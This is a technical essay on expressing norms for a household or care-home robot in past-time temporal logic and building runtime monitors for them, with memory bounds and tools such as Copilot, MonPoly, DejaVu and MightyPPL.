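Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms. People can violate a norm without making the system of norms inconsistent, and they can sometimes compensate for the violation, after which their conduct still counts as legal, though less than ideal. Norms also grant permissions. To show the difficulty, Governatori invents a Privacy Act with three sections:

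1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company collects personal and medical information without a court order, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses collecting the personal information, but doesn't make that collection permitted, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori translates "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens", and adds an operator for compensation. All the resulting formulas are true of the company's conduct, so checking them does not reveal the violation.

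Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. Permission to do something does not mean that it will eventually happen. They sort all possible runs into three classes using ordinary LTL:

- **Compliant:** G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
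- **Violating:** F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

Every run belongs to exactly one class, and the company's run is correctly classed as violating. The reply refutes the claim that LTL cannot express these norms. Like "every promise kept eventually", F destroy has no deadline, and Alechina and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real law would set a time limit.

For promises, past operators also remove a difficulty that Governatori met on the way. If G ¬A expresses a prohibition, then G ¬A ∧ A, which should mean "forbidden but done", is a contradiction. A promise written as F kept has the same defect, since it cannot be true if the robot never brings the pills. But *pending* records that the promise binds the robot and predicts nothing. *Pending* ∧ *due* is true exactly when the deadline arrives and the robot has not kept its promise, and it can trigger compensation:

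G((pending ∧ due) → (¬end U (apologise ∧ ¬end)))

The robot must then apologise before the man goes to bed. *Pending* also stays true after the deadline, so the robot still owes him the pills. A separate operator for permission is unnecessary here, because the robot breaks no rule by charging once the man has released it.

Two parts of the objection still hold. First, LTL formulas can sort evenings into those with punctual pills, those with late pills and an apology, and those with neither, but the designer has to rank them separately. Second, LTL formulas are harder to maintain when one norm depends on another. Section 3 of the Act refers to whatever section 1 permits, but the LTL version has to repeat the condition *order* in both places. If the legislature also allowed people to consent to the collection of personal information, section 3 could stay as it is, but the designer would have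 to change the LTL condition for medical information as well as the one for personal information. Similarly, if the daughter may borrow the robot whenever no promise requires it to stay in the house, the formula for that norm must list every such promise, and the designer has to update it whenever the robot can make a new kind.

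## Building the monitor and counting its memory

Once a designer has written a norm as G(α), where α is a pure-past formula, a program can write the monitor. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, published an algorithm for this as part of a project to test NASA's software while it runs. It relies on the one-step equivalence given earlier for "since" and on similar update rules for the other operators:

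| Formula | True now when | Value "before" step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y A | A before | false |
| O A | A now ∨ (O A) before | false |
| H A | A now ∧ (H A) before | true |
| A S B | B now ∨ (A now ∧ (A S B) before) | false |

The value for H starts as true because A has not yet failed. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. List the subformulas of α from smallest to largest, so that each one comes after its parts.
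2. Reserve two places in memory for each subformula, one for its value at the previous step and one for its value now. Fill in the starting values.
3. At each step, read which propositions are true and work down the list, computing each value from the values above it and the stored ones.
4. If the last entry, α itself, is false, report a breach.
5. Copy the new values over the old ones and wait for the next step.

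### The refusal norm over eight steps

For ask → ¬Y(¬reopen S refuse), the list has eight entries: *ask*, *reopen*, *refuse*, ¬reopen, ¬reopen S refuse, Y(¬reopen S refuse), the negation of that, and the whole formula. The update rules use only one of the eight previous values, that of ¬reopen S refuse. The monitor therefore stores the same single bit as the variable r derived earlier, and the whole program is short:

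```
before = false
at every step:
    now = refuse or (not reopen and before)
    if ask and before: report a breach
    before = now
```

In the following run, the man refuses, reopens the subject and refuses again, and the robot asks four times.

| Step | Event | ¬reopen S refuse, before | ¬reopen S refuse, now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ask | false | false | no breach |
| 1 | refuse | false | true | no breach |
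| 2 | none | true | true | no breach |
| 3 | ask | true | true | **breach** |
| 4 | reopen | true | false | no breach |
| 5 | ask | false | false | no breach |
| 6 | refuse | false | true | no breach |
| 7 | ask | true | true | **breach** |

The monitor keeps only the value in the fourth column, which moves to the third column of the next row. The questions at steps 3 and 7, counting from 0, are breaches because the stored bit is true when the robot asks.

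The program printed in the 2002 paper does not check for breaches at step 0. It uses the first event only to fill in the stored values and starts checking at the second, so a monitor copied from it would not report a robot that entered the bedroom uninvited at step 0. The paper also defines "previously φ" at the first step as the current value of φ, whereas Y φ is false there. Roşu's later version of the algorithm avoids both problems by setting every stored bit to false and running the same loop from the first event.

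Checking which propositions are true may take longer than evaluating the formula. Havelund and Roşu therefore rearrange the tests so that the monitor checks a proposition only when its value can affect the result. In the refusal norm, *reopen* matters only while a refusal stands. If the robot needs a slow speech-recognition program to decide whether the man has reopened the subject, it can skip that test when no refusal stands. Their procedure for finding the shortest arrangement may have to check exponentially many candidates, but it runs only once, before the monitor starts.

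### Time and memory

At each step the monitor does a fixed amount of work for each subformula, so the time per step is proportional to the length of the formula. Neither this time nor the memory used depends on how long the robot has been running. A program that stored the whole trace and evaluated the formula over all of it at every step would slow down as the trace grew, which with one-second steps would be by 86,400 steps a day.

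The monitor needs only one bit to reach its verdict, but a robot that has to justify its behaviour also needs a log. If the man's daughter asks why the robot never suggests a walk, the bit shows that a refusal is still in force, but not when he refused or what he said.

The 2002 paper already notes that a monitor needs only one stored bit for each temporal operator. Its main example has nine subformulas, and the program uses the previous values of only three. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (Roşu 2007) gives an algorithm that produces this smaller monitor directly. If a formula has k temporal operators and all are Y or S, the monitor needs memory proportional to k, and each step still takes time proportional to the formula's length.

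With nested operators, the monitor has to update the inner ones first. Suppose a hotel robot may enter a room only if a guest who was checked in invited it, and since then the guest has neither told it to leave nor checked out:

enter → Y(¬(leave ∨ checkout) S (invite ∧ (¬checkout S checkin)))

Call the inner "since" *staying* and the outer one *welcome*. The updates are:

- staying now = checkin ∨ (¬checkout ∧ staying before)
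- welcome now = (invite ∧ staying now) ∨ (¬(leave ∨ checkout) ∧ welcome before)

If a guest checks in and invites the robot in the same step, the invitation counts only because the second line uses the new value of *staying*. Roşu stores the new bits separately from the old ones until the step ends, so that Y still refers to the old values.

The refusal norm contains one Y and one S, so Roşu's algorithm reserves two bits for it. Both bits record whether a refusal stood at the previous step. The recipe by Bacchus and colleagues, described earlier, avoids the duplicate bit. A designer can count one bit for each different subformula whose main operator is S, O or H, and one for each Y that applies to anything else.

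### Why fewer bits are not enough

Suppose the robot can make n different proposals, such as a walk, a bath and a phone call, and the man can refuse and reopen each one independently. The norm consists of n copies of the refusal norm joined by ∧, so n bits are enough. No monitor can work with fewer:

1. At step 0 the man refuses all n proposals, and at step 1 he reopens some of them. He can choose which ones in 2ⁿ ways, so there are 2ⁿ possible histories.
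2. Any two of these histories differ on at least one proposal. Say that the refusal of the bath stands after one history but not after the other.
3. If the robot proposes the bath at step 2, it commits a breach after the one history and not after the other.
4. A monitor that was in the same state after both histories would give the same verdict at step 2, and would be wrong in one of the two cases. It therefore needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ histories.
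5. A memory of m bits has only 2ᵐ states, so m must be at least n.

Roşu makes the same argument for any k unrelated past formulas where a different event can test each one. Since his algorithm needs memory proportional to k, no other algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor for such formulas. The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so it also applies to hand-written flags, a rule engine or a neural network.

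### The norm determines the least memory

The minimum memory needed to monitor a norm depends on how many histories the monitor must distinguish to judge later events correctly, and rewriting the norm in another notation doesn't change that number. In a 2012 article, also called *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, Roşu states the general principle that the resources needed to monitor a property depend on the property itself, not on how it is described.

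For the earlier norm about matching the first visitor, the obvious future translation with ten features is over a thousand times as long as the past formula. But a monitor for either one has to store only whether the first visitor has come and, if so, that visitor's ten features and treatment. That makes 1 + 2¹¹ = 2,049 possible states, which fit into 12 bits.

A norm that is short to write can still need a monitor with a very large memory. Extended regular expressions, which add "not" to ordinary regular expressions, describe exactly the same properties but sometimes in far fewer symbols. In a 2007 report, Roşu constructs extended expressions whose length grows only as n³, while the memory of any monitor for them grows as a tower of n exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Rewriting such a norm as an ordinary regular expression would make it vastly longer without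 reducing the memory needed.

Past formulas are convenient because counting their operators gives an upper limit on the memory. The limit is sometimes too high. Suppose the robot may serve a guest only after it has knocked, then been let in, then greeted the guest:

serve → YO(greet ∧ YO(admit ∧ YO knock))

This monitor stores three bits, each recording whether the robot has completed one of the three stages. The robot must complete the stages in order, so only four of the eight combinations can occur, and two bits would be enough. Saving one bit is hardly worth making the code harder to read.

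Monitoring some norms takes unlimited memory. If etiquette required a prime number of knocks, the robot would have to keep a count that could grow without limit. Roşu (2012) uses norms of this kind, with an arbitrary set of permitted numbers instead of the primes, to prove that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily hard, and that for some sets no program can do it. Pure-past formulas over a fixed list of propositions cannot express such norms, so their monitors never need unlimited memory. Norms about an open-ended number of people or about exact time limits need more than a fixed list of propositions.

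### Bits and automaton states

Planning and verification programs often turn a norm into an automaton, which is a set of states and a table giving the next state for each combination of state and events. For twenty independent refusals, the monitor needs 20 bits, and an explicit automaton needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. While it runs, the automaton stores only the number of its current state, which also takes 20 bits. It takes more space overall because its table has more than a million rows, while the monitor has twenty one-line update rules.

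Roşu therefore warns against measuring the difficulty of a norm by the size of its automaton. The property "every 2ⁿ-th event is *a*" needs 2ⁿ states, but a program can check it with an n-bit counter. (Past formulas cannot express this property at all for n ≥ 1, because it requires counting.)

Monitoring step by step an arbitrary LTL formula with future operators can take memory exponential in the length of the formula, as Roşu recalls from earlier work.

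| Notation | Memory of a monitor in the worst case | States of an explicit deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-past formula with k temporal operators | k bits | 2ᵏ |
| LTL formula of length m | exponential in m | doubly exponential in m |
| Extended regular expression of length m | a tower of exponentials that gets taller as m grows | a taller tower still |

Adding past operators to LTL doesn't change the order of growth of the worst-case automaton size. In *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (October 2026), Lidell and Piterman translate LTL with past into two kinds of automaton with at most doubly exponentially many states, which is the best possible order of growth. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) allows a choice of next state only finitely often, while a deterministic parity automaton (DPA) never allows one. Both accept or reject infinite runs,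 so they can handle "every promise kept eventually".

The translation stores the past by rewriting the formula as it reads the trace. At first, ¬reopen S refuse requires a refusal. After a step at which the man refuses, the translation replaces S with a weaker "since" that is also true if there has been no reopening from then on. The new operator records the refusal, so the remaining trace doesn't need to contain one. A program can build the states as it needs them, whereas earlier methods for building these two kinds of automaton started by constructing a nondeterministic one. Lidell and Piterman had not yet implemented the method, and they want to find out whether the shorter formulas make up for the extra work of handling past operators.

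Worst-case bounds can far exceed the number of states a particular norm needs. The refusal norm has size 6 by that paper's measure, and for this size the bound on the main part of the automaton, even after an optimisation, is 2 to the power 2⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states. The norm needs only two states while the robot complies and a third after a breach. A designer who only wants to detect breaches of a prohibition can use the one-bit loop instead of either kind of automaton.

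### FRET, Ogma and Copilot

Three open-source tools from NASA and its partners take a designer from structured English to a running monitor. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, connected them to ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. A ROS 2 robot runs many separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels, called topics. The process has four stages:

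1. The designer types a requirement into FRET in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. A requirement has up to six fields: a scope, a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", a timing and a response. FRET translates it into a past-time formula, which may include time limits.
2. Ogma turns the formula into a program in Copilot, a language for writing monitors.
3. Copilot's compiler turns that program into C code with a function called `step()`. Each call to `step()` evaluates the norm once and, if there is a breach, calls a function that the designer supplies.
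4. Ogma wraps the C code in a ROS 2 node. The node subscribes to the topics that carry the monitor's inputs and publishes an empty message whenever the robot breaks the norm. A separate node writes the breaches to a log.

The example in the 2022 paper is a drone whose motors must not draw a high current for too long in strong wind. For the refusal norm, a designer could enter *refuse* as the condition, the robot as the component, "until *reopen*" as the timing and "not *ask*" as the response. This is close to the original formula but differs in two ways. In FRETISH, the response is due from the moment the condition becomes true, so the robot would breach the norm if it asked in the same step as the first refusal. Also, if *refuse* is true at two successive steps, the condition becomes true only at the first. If the man reopened the subject and refused again within the second step, the robot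 could then ask, although the original formula forbids it. A designer can use FRET's simulator to look for such differences.

A designer who already has a past formula can skip FRET and write it in Copilot. Copilot's library calls the four operators `previous`, `eventuallyPrev`, `alwaysBeen` and `since`. Once the program has declared its three inputs, one line is enough for the refusal norm:

```
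trigger "breach" (ask && previous (since (not reopen) refuse)) []
```

The designer has to compile the monitor before the robot starts. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes an earlier use of the three tools on NASA's software for unmanned aircraft, where new requirements meant generating new monitors and reinstalling the system before the flight. A robot with such monitors could not take on a new kind of norm while it was running.

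### When the generated node takes a step

The ROS 2 node that Perez and colleagues describe keeps the latest value of each input and evaluates every monitor again whenever any input arrives. This suits measurements such as wind speed, but with events it can produce false reports of a breach. Suppose the robot asks about the walk and *ask* stays true because no message has reset it. The man refuses, which is not yet a breach. When the next message arrives on any topic the node reads, *ask* is still true and the man refused at the previous step, so the node reports a breach, although the robot asked only once. To prevent this, the designer must make each event proposition true for one evaluation only.

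Time limits have a similar problem. A condition that must persist for ten time units has to hold over a fixed number of evaluations, but messages may arrive at irregular intervals. Perez and colleagues planned to let designers run the monitors on a fixed clock instead. ROS 2 support was a prototype in 2022 and was part of the regular release by version 1.10 of Ogma (Perez, 2025).

### From the Copilot program to C

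Copilot's compiler accepts a program only if its values depend on a finite stretch of the past. It stores that stretch in a fixed-length array, with a counter marking the current position. A thermostat that averages the last five temperatures gets an array of five numbers. A single remembered truth value gets an array of one, which together with its counter takes about nine bytes on a 64-bit processor. That is 72 times the theoretical minimum of one bit, but a robot could still store a hundred refusals in less than a kilobyte. According to Copilot's documentation, the generated C code uses constant memory and constant time.

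An error in the compiler could still make the C code behave differently from the Copilot program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each compiled monitor separately. It translates both programs into logical formulas and proves that corresponding states stay matched from one step to the next. If the proof succeeds, both programs call the same functions with the same values at every step, whatever the inputs. Running the tool on Copilot's own test examples revealed several compiler bugs, including unsafe use of memory and a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for the sign of zero. The developers have since fixed these bugs.

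The proof shows that the C code matches the Copilot specification, but it doesn't check whether the formula expresses the norm correctly. If the designer leaves out a reset event, the C code will leave it out too, and CopilotVerifier's proof will still succeed.

### Reporting a breach and preventing it

The nodes that Ogma generates report violations but do not stop the robot. *Ogma*, in the documentation for Space ROS, a version of ROS for spacecraft, states that the user is responsible for deciding how to respond to a violation. For the refusal norm, a report that arrives after the robot has asked the man the question is too late to spare him from it.

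ROSMonitoring, another set of tools for ROS, can intervene. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended it to long-running tasks such as driving to another room. Their monitor sits between the program that requests a task and the program that carries it out. It can refuse the request or cancel a task that has already begun. When it refuses a request, it sends back a proper rejection, because the requesting program would otherwise wait forever. In a simulation of a mobile robot with an arm, the monitor let the robot drive only when the arm was in a safe position, and rejected new arm movements while the robot was driving.

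## Memory for many people, many requests and time limits

The monitor for one man and one request stores a single bit. Suppose the robot now works in a care home, where it deals with 200 residents, staff and regular visitors and can make 50 kinds of request. A designer could write 10,000 copies of the refusal norm, but the list would be out of date as soon as somebody new arrived. A quantified formula states the norm once for every person p and every request r:

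G ∀p ∀r (ask(p, r) → ¬Y(¬reopen(p, r) S refuse(p, r)))

The propositions now have arguments, so refuse(p, r) is true when person p refuses request r. Because the same p appears throughout, only the person who refused can lift the refusal. This prevents the earlier error of pooling a father's answers with his daughter's. In *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, Havelund, Peled and Ulus use the same combination of operators for files, where a program may close a file only if it has opened the file and not closed it since.

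### One entry for each standing refusal

The monitor replaces the single bit with a table of the pairs for which a refusal stands. It checks each question against the table from the previous step, then removes the pairs that people have reopened and adds the new refusals.

| Step | Events | Table after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuse(Ida, walk) | (Ida, walk) | no breach |
| 1 | refuse(Tom, bath) | (Ida, walk), (Tom, bath) | no breach |
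| 2 | ask(Tom, walk) | (Ida, walk), (Tom, bath) | no breach |
| 3 | reopen(Ida, walk) | (Tom, bath) | no breach |
| 4 | ask(Ida, walk), ask(Tom, bath) | (Tom, bath) | **breach**, for Tom's bath only |

For a fixed list of people and requests, the quantified formula is just shorthand for a long propositional one, and constant memory is enough. But recording n independent refusals takes n bits, and a care home keeps admitting new residents, so no fixed number of bits is enough for every trace. *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* makes the same point about quantified past formulas in general.

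The table still takes only 1.25 kB, with one bit for each of the 200 × 50 = 10,000 pairs of person and request. Alternatively, the monitor can store only the refusals that still stand. Eight bits are enough to number the people and six to number the requests, so each entry fits into two bytes and 300 refusals take 600 bytes. This list is smaller than the table as long as fewer than 625 refusals stand. A raw log with one 16-byte event per second, 12 hours a day, would reach about 252 MB in a year, some 200,000 times the size of the table. The robot also needs a directory that links names or faces to numbers, which probably takes more space than the refusals do.

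Memory grows faster if a norm relates people to one another. Suppose any resident can tell the robot not to mention a particular request to a particular other person. That makes 200 × 199 × 50 = 1.99 million combinations, or about 249 kB at one bit each.

### Time limits

A designer may want a refusal to lapse after 30 days:

ask(p, r) → ¬(¬reopen(p, r) S(0,30d] refuse(p, r))

The interval (0,30d] requires the refusal to be more than zero and at most 30 days old. If every step has its own timestamp, excluding zero makes Y unnecessary, because a refusal in the same step as the question has age zero. Dropping Y also avoids its earlier problem with time limits, since the formula now measures the refusal's age from the question instead of from the previous step. This changes one verdict by allowing the robot to ask in the same step as a reopening.

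For this norm, the monitor needs to store only the time of the latest refusal for each pair, because if any refusal in the last 30 days still stands, the latest one does too. A reopening erases the stored time. Storing 10,000 timestamps at four bytes each takes 40 kB.

For a minimum age, the monitor stores the earliest time instead. If the robot may ask new residents for feedback only after they have lived in the home for a week, the monitor stores each person's first day. After that week, it can replace the date with a single bit, because the condition stays true from then on.

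To follow the norm "at most three reminders in 24 hours", the robot must store the last three reminder times for each pair. Before giving another reminder, it checks the oldest of the three. If that time is less than 24 hours ago, a fourth reminder would breach the norm. Otherwise the robot may give the reminder, and the new time replaces the oldest.

| Norm | Stored for each pair | 10,000 pairs |
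|---|---|---|
| Not again while a refusal stands | 1 bit | 1.25 kB |
| Not again within 30 days | the latest refusal time | 40 kB |
| At most three reminders in 24 hours | the last three reminder times | 120 kB |

To check a norm that limits a total, a monitor may have to store every event in the window. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, give the example of a bank customer who may withdraw at most $10,000 in any 30 days. Alice breaks the rule by withdrawing $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30. The monitor has to store the date and amount of each withdrawal, not just a running total, so that it can subtract the right amount when a withdrawal leaves the window.

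### Windows that start some time ago

Suppose residents can answer "ask me later", and the robot may then return to the request only between one and two hours afterwards. For one resident and one request, the norm is:

askAgain → O[1h,2h] later

A "later" from ten minutes ago will permit a question in 50 minutes, so the monitor must keep it. The monitor must also keep older answers when a new one arrives. If a resident says "later" at 6:00 and again at 7:10, the robot may ask at 7:30 because of the first answer and at 8:30 because of the second. If steps last a second, a monitor that keeps every such time for two hours may have to hold about 7,200 of them for one pair.

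If three of these times fall within an hour, the monitor can delete the middle one, because the periods that the first and last answers permit leave no gap between them. Deleting every such time leaves at most four in any two hours. This helps less as the window narrows. For "exactly one hour ago" it does not help at all, because each pattern of answers over the last 3,600 seconds leads to a different pattern of verdicts over the next hour. The monitor therefore needs 3,600 bits for each pair.

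The designer should also check that the norm as written is the intended one. If each new "later" is meant to replace the one before, it is enough to store the latest time.

### Tables of past events: Chomicki's method and MonPoly

Database researchers faced the storage problem early, because rules about how data may change over time can refer to any earlier state of a database. *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (Chomicki, 1995) showed how to check such rules without keeping the earlier states. The method adds a table for each part of the formula that begins with a temporal operator, with one column for each variable in that part. The table of standing refusals, with one column for people and one for requests, is an example. After each change to the database, the method computes the new tables from the old ones with the same one-step rule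 that updates the single bit.

Toman's *Logical Data Expiration* gives an upper bound on the memory this takes. If n different values have appeared and the widest table has k columns, the stored data grow at most in proportion to nᵏ, however long the history is. For time limits, the method adds a column for each entry's age and treats all ages beyond the limit alike.

MonPoly, the tool that checked the grant foundation's log against the GDPR formulas, extends this approach. Its algorithm comes from *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008). For "since" with a time limit, the algorithm stores each entry with its age, increases the age as time passes, and deletes the entry when it is too old for the window. If the window has only a minimum age, it stops increasing an entry's age once the entry reaches that minimum, and it can keep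 just the oldest of several identical entries. Basin and colleagues prove that the number of stored entries is at most polynomial in the number of different values seen so far. This bound holds only if a limited number of steps can share a timestamp.

The algorithm also accepts future operators with a deadline, as in "a manager approves the report within six days", and delays its verdict until the deadline has passed. MonPoly's tables must be finite, so it cannot store the set of everyone who has *not* refused a walk, which includes people the robot has never met. The tool can rewrite some formulas to avoid such sets, and it rejects those it cannot rewrite.

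MonPoly has processed far larger logs than a care-home robot would produce. In a study with Google, researchers used it to check a two-year log of more than 26 billion events (0.4 TB). They split the log into slices and monitored each one separately. The tool's developers still consider its worst-case memory use a weakness. In *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider and Traytel (2019) proved that a working monitor based on a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm is correct.

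### Decision diagrams: DejaVu

DejaVu, the tool that Havelund and colleagues built, numbers people and requests in the order in which they first appear and stores sets of these numbers as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of a number, and each path through it ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram omits questions that make no difference and stores identical parts only once. If the people numbered 0 to 127 have all refused a walk and nobody else has, the diagram for the walk needs only the question of whether the first of the eight bits is 0. Irregular sets compress less well, and in the worst case the diagram grows with the number of people times the number of requests, as a plain table does.

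To get the set of everyone who has not refused, DejaVu only has to swap the true and false endings of its decision diagram. It reserves one number for all the people who have not yet appeared in the events, so the new set includes them too. A designer can therefore use negation freely, which MonPoly's tables do not allow. However, the 2017 version of DejaVu has no time limits, so it could not monitor the 30-day norm. In their experiments, Havelund and colleagues found that DejaVu performed substantially better than related work.

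### One truth value for each remaining time: Thati and Roşu

*Monitoring Algorithms for Metric Temporal Logic Specifications* (Thati and Roşu, 2003) handles time limits without storing timestamps. Its formulas have no variables, so each pair needs its own copy of the formula. Suppose ten seconds have passed since the previous step and nobody has refused or reopened anything in the current step. Then "refused within the last 30 days" is true now if "refused within the last 30 days minus ten seconds" was true at the previous step. The monitor therefore keeps a truth value for the original window and for every shifted version of it.

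For formulas with only past operators, the memory and the time per event grow in proportion to the length of the formula plus the sum of its time limits, so both depend heavily on the unit of time. A 30-day limit measured in seconds needs about 2.6 million truth values, or 324 kB, for a single pair, whereas one timestamp would take four bytes. Measured in days, the same limit needs about 30 bits.

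The method saves more memory for windows that start some time ago. The one-to-two-hour norm takes about 7,200 bits (900 bytes) however often the resident says "later", while a list of 7,200 four-byte times takes 28.8 kB. Formulas with future operators can need much more memory. Thati and Roşu construct some for which any monitor needs memory doubly exponential in the formula's length.

### Checking timed norms before the robot runs: MightyPPL

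*MIGHTYPPL* (Ho, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) introduces MightyPPL, a tool for use before the robot starts. It translates a formula with time limits into timed automata, which have clocks that they can reset and compare with constants. Other programs can then check whether a set of norms is consistent, or whether a model of the robot obeys them in every possible run. Like MonPoly and DejaVu, MightyPPL accepts past operators, but its formulas have no variables for people or requests.

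The automaton's clocks correspond to the stored times in the memory budget. "Since" with only a maximum or only a minimum age needs one clock. For the 30-day norm, the automaton resets the clock at each refusal, which is equivalent to storing the time of the latest one. A window with both limits needs more clocks. The older tool MightyL accepted only future operators, and the number of automaton states it needed for such windows grew exponentially. MightyPPL uses small identical automata, each used in turn in a fixed order. Ho and colleagues report that it is sometimes more than a hundred times as fast as MightyL.

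MightyPPL can also express the limit on reminders directly. Its Pnueli modalities are true when several events happen in a given order within a time window. The rule allows the robot to give a reminder only if the past modality for three earlier reminders in the last 24 hours is false. This takes three clocks, just as the running monitor needs three stored times.

Unlike in LTL at step 0, past operators add expressive power to the timed logic that MightyPPL extends, as Ho and colleagues point out.

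### When the monitor can delete an entry

Toman defines deletion as safe if the remaining data give the same answers as the full history would, both now and however the history continues. An entry can become unnecessary for two reasons. It may no longer be able to affect any verdict, like a refusal that the resident has reopened or one that is 31 days old under the 30-day norm. Or another entry may make it redundant, as a newer refusal does to an older one. Toman shows that a method that looks only for the first kind of entry cannot keep memory bounded. If a norm depends on whether a resident has ever accepted a walk, every acceptance is relevant, but only one needs to be kept.

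No program can find the smallest possible store for every formula in a sufficiently expressive language. A formula that can never be true needs no stored data, so finding the smallest store for every formula would require recognising all such formulas, which no program can do.

The monitor can sometimes discard its records of people as well as of refusals. *BDDs on the Run*, by Havelund and Peled, describes a later version of DejaVu that can reuse a person's number once its stored sets no longer distinguish that person from someone it has never seen. The paper's example numbers files with two bits, which leaves room for three files because one of the four numbers stands for all unseen files. A program opens three files, closes them all, reopens the first and then opens a fourth. No number is free, but the monitor can reuse one that belonged to a closed file, because a closed file has the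 same status as an unseen one. If at most N files are open at once, the monitor needs space for only N.

Similarly, under the refusal norm, a visitor who has reopened every refused subject is equivalent to a stranger, so the monitor can delete the visitor's name. But if the robot may introduce itself to each person only once, it has to remember everyone it has met.

Other deletions change verdicts, and the effect depends on the norm. If the monitor loses a standing refusal, the robot may ask again and the monitor will report no breach. A robot that frees memory by discarding its oldest entries will therefore pester people who refused long ago. If it has to discard something, permissions are safer to discard, because losing a standing invitation only keeps the robot out of a room it was allowed to enter.

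Changing a norm can also require events that the monitor has already deleted. If the designer extends the 30-day limit to 60 days, the monitor has already deleted refusals between 31 and 60 days old, and its verdicts become reliable only after another 30 days. Toman describes the same delay for a database that keeps its last five states and switches to keeping ten. A norm on a new subject may require information that the monitor never stored, such as the number of times each resident has refused. The monitor cannot safely delete anything if people may later ask any question about the past.

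### Data protection and the record of refusals

A list of who refused what is personal data, and an entry such as "refused her insulin" also reveals health information. Article 5 of the GDPR lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as necessary for the purpose for which it is processed, but the robot needs a record of a refusal to respect it later. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but a care home cannot rely on that exemption for its residents' data.

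If a company deletes every trace of a customer who has objected to its advertising letters, it may write to that customer again after buying a new address list. Companies therefore keep suppression lists, which hold just enough information to recognise the people they must not contact.

The table of standing refusals can serve as the robot's suppression list. Each entry needs a person, a request and perhaps a time, but no recording of the conversation. The full log is harder to justify, though the home may need part of it for a while to explain the robot's behaviour. Replacing names and requests with scrambled codes would not make the table anonymous, because anyone who knew the coding method could try all 10,000 pairs of names and requests.

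The basic norm has no point at which a refusal stops mattering, so deleting the records of a resident who moves out could change a verdict if that person returned. The designer can avoid this by making departure a reset event:

G ∀p ∀r (ask(p, r) → ¬Y(¬(reopen(p, r) ∨ left(p)) S refuse(p, r)))

Once *left* is true of a person, their earlier refusals can no longer affect a verdict, so the monitor can safely delete them. Visitors rarely announce that they will not be back, so the designer could make *left* true after a year without a visit. The monitor would then also have to store the time of each person's last visit, which takes another 800 bytes for 200 people. A shorter period would protect privacy better, but more returning visitors would have to refuse the same request again.

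## Recording the events the formulas refer to

The verdict of a past formula depends on the trace, which contains only what the robot has recorded. If the man declines the walk and the robot doesn't hear him, *refuse* is false at that step, and the monitor correctly evaluates the formula on an incorrect trace. A proof that the monitor matches its formula doesn't prevent this error.

### How long an error lasts

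Suppose the robot misses one refusal in ten. The man declines the walk in the morning and says no more about it. The robot then checks once an hour, ten times in all, whether it may propose the walk again. If it heard the refusal, all ten verdicts are right, but if it missed the refusal, the monitor's bit stays false and all ten are wrong.

A static rule, such as keeping a metre away from people, fails differently. Suppose the robot is too close to the man at each of ten checks, and its sensor misjudges the distance with probability 0.1, independently each time.

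| In ten checks | Refusal norm | Distance norm |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong verdicts | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one wrong verdict | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 10% | one in ten billion |

An error about distance lasts only until the next reading, while an error about the refusal lasts all day. A designer who tests only the average error rate will not notice this difference, because the average is the same in both cases.

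The monitor's update rule determines when the error ends:

now = refuse ∨ (¬reopen ∧ before)

Reset events also limit the damage from recording errors. When the robot records a refusal or a reopening, the bit's new value does not depend on its old one, so the next event of either type corrects the bit, whether the robot missed an earlier event or recorded one that never happened. An error lasts one step with Y alone but can last forever with O. For example, if the robot mistakes a line of television dialogue for a refusal, O refuse stays true permanently.

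A robot that wrongly concludes it may ask again can often correct its record, because the man repeats his refusal. If it always repeats a question when its record allows, and misses each refusal independently with probability 0.1, it asks wrongly at least once after 10% of refusals, at least twice after 1%, and so on, for an average of about 0.11 unwanted questions per refusal. But if the robot missed the first refusal because the man speaks softly, it will probably miss the next one too. A missed reopening isn't corrected this way, because the robot stays silent and the man has no reason to repeat himself.

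### Where the errors come from

The robot may fail to hear an event, or to see it if the man only shakes his head. Repeating the answer back ("No walk today, then") exposes refusals that the robot recorded by mistake, but not those it missed. Since a refusal usually follows a question, the designer can catch missed ones by having the robot record *refuse* if it has asked and recognises no clear "yes" within half a minute. Some silences will then count as refusals, but this is safer than missing a refusal.

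The robot may also attribute an event to the wrong person. If it mistakes Ida for Tom when she declines a walk, the table of standing refusals will list Tom instead of Ida. The robot may then ask Ida again, and it will not ask Tom at all.

The formula does not specify when two wordings express the same request. If the robot records "Shall we get some air?" separately from "Would you like a walk?", it can repeat a refused request in new words without violating the norm. If it records both as "going out", a refused walk also stops it from mentioning a doctor's appointment, which falls under the same label.

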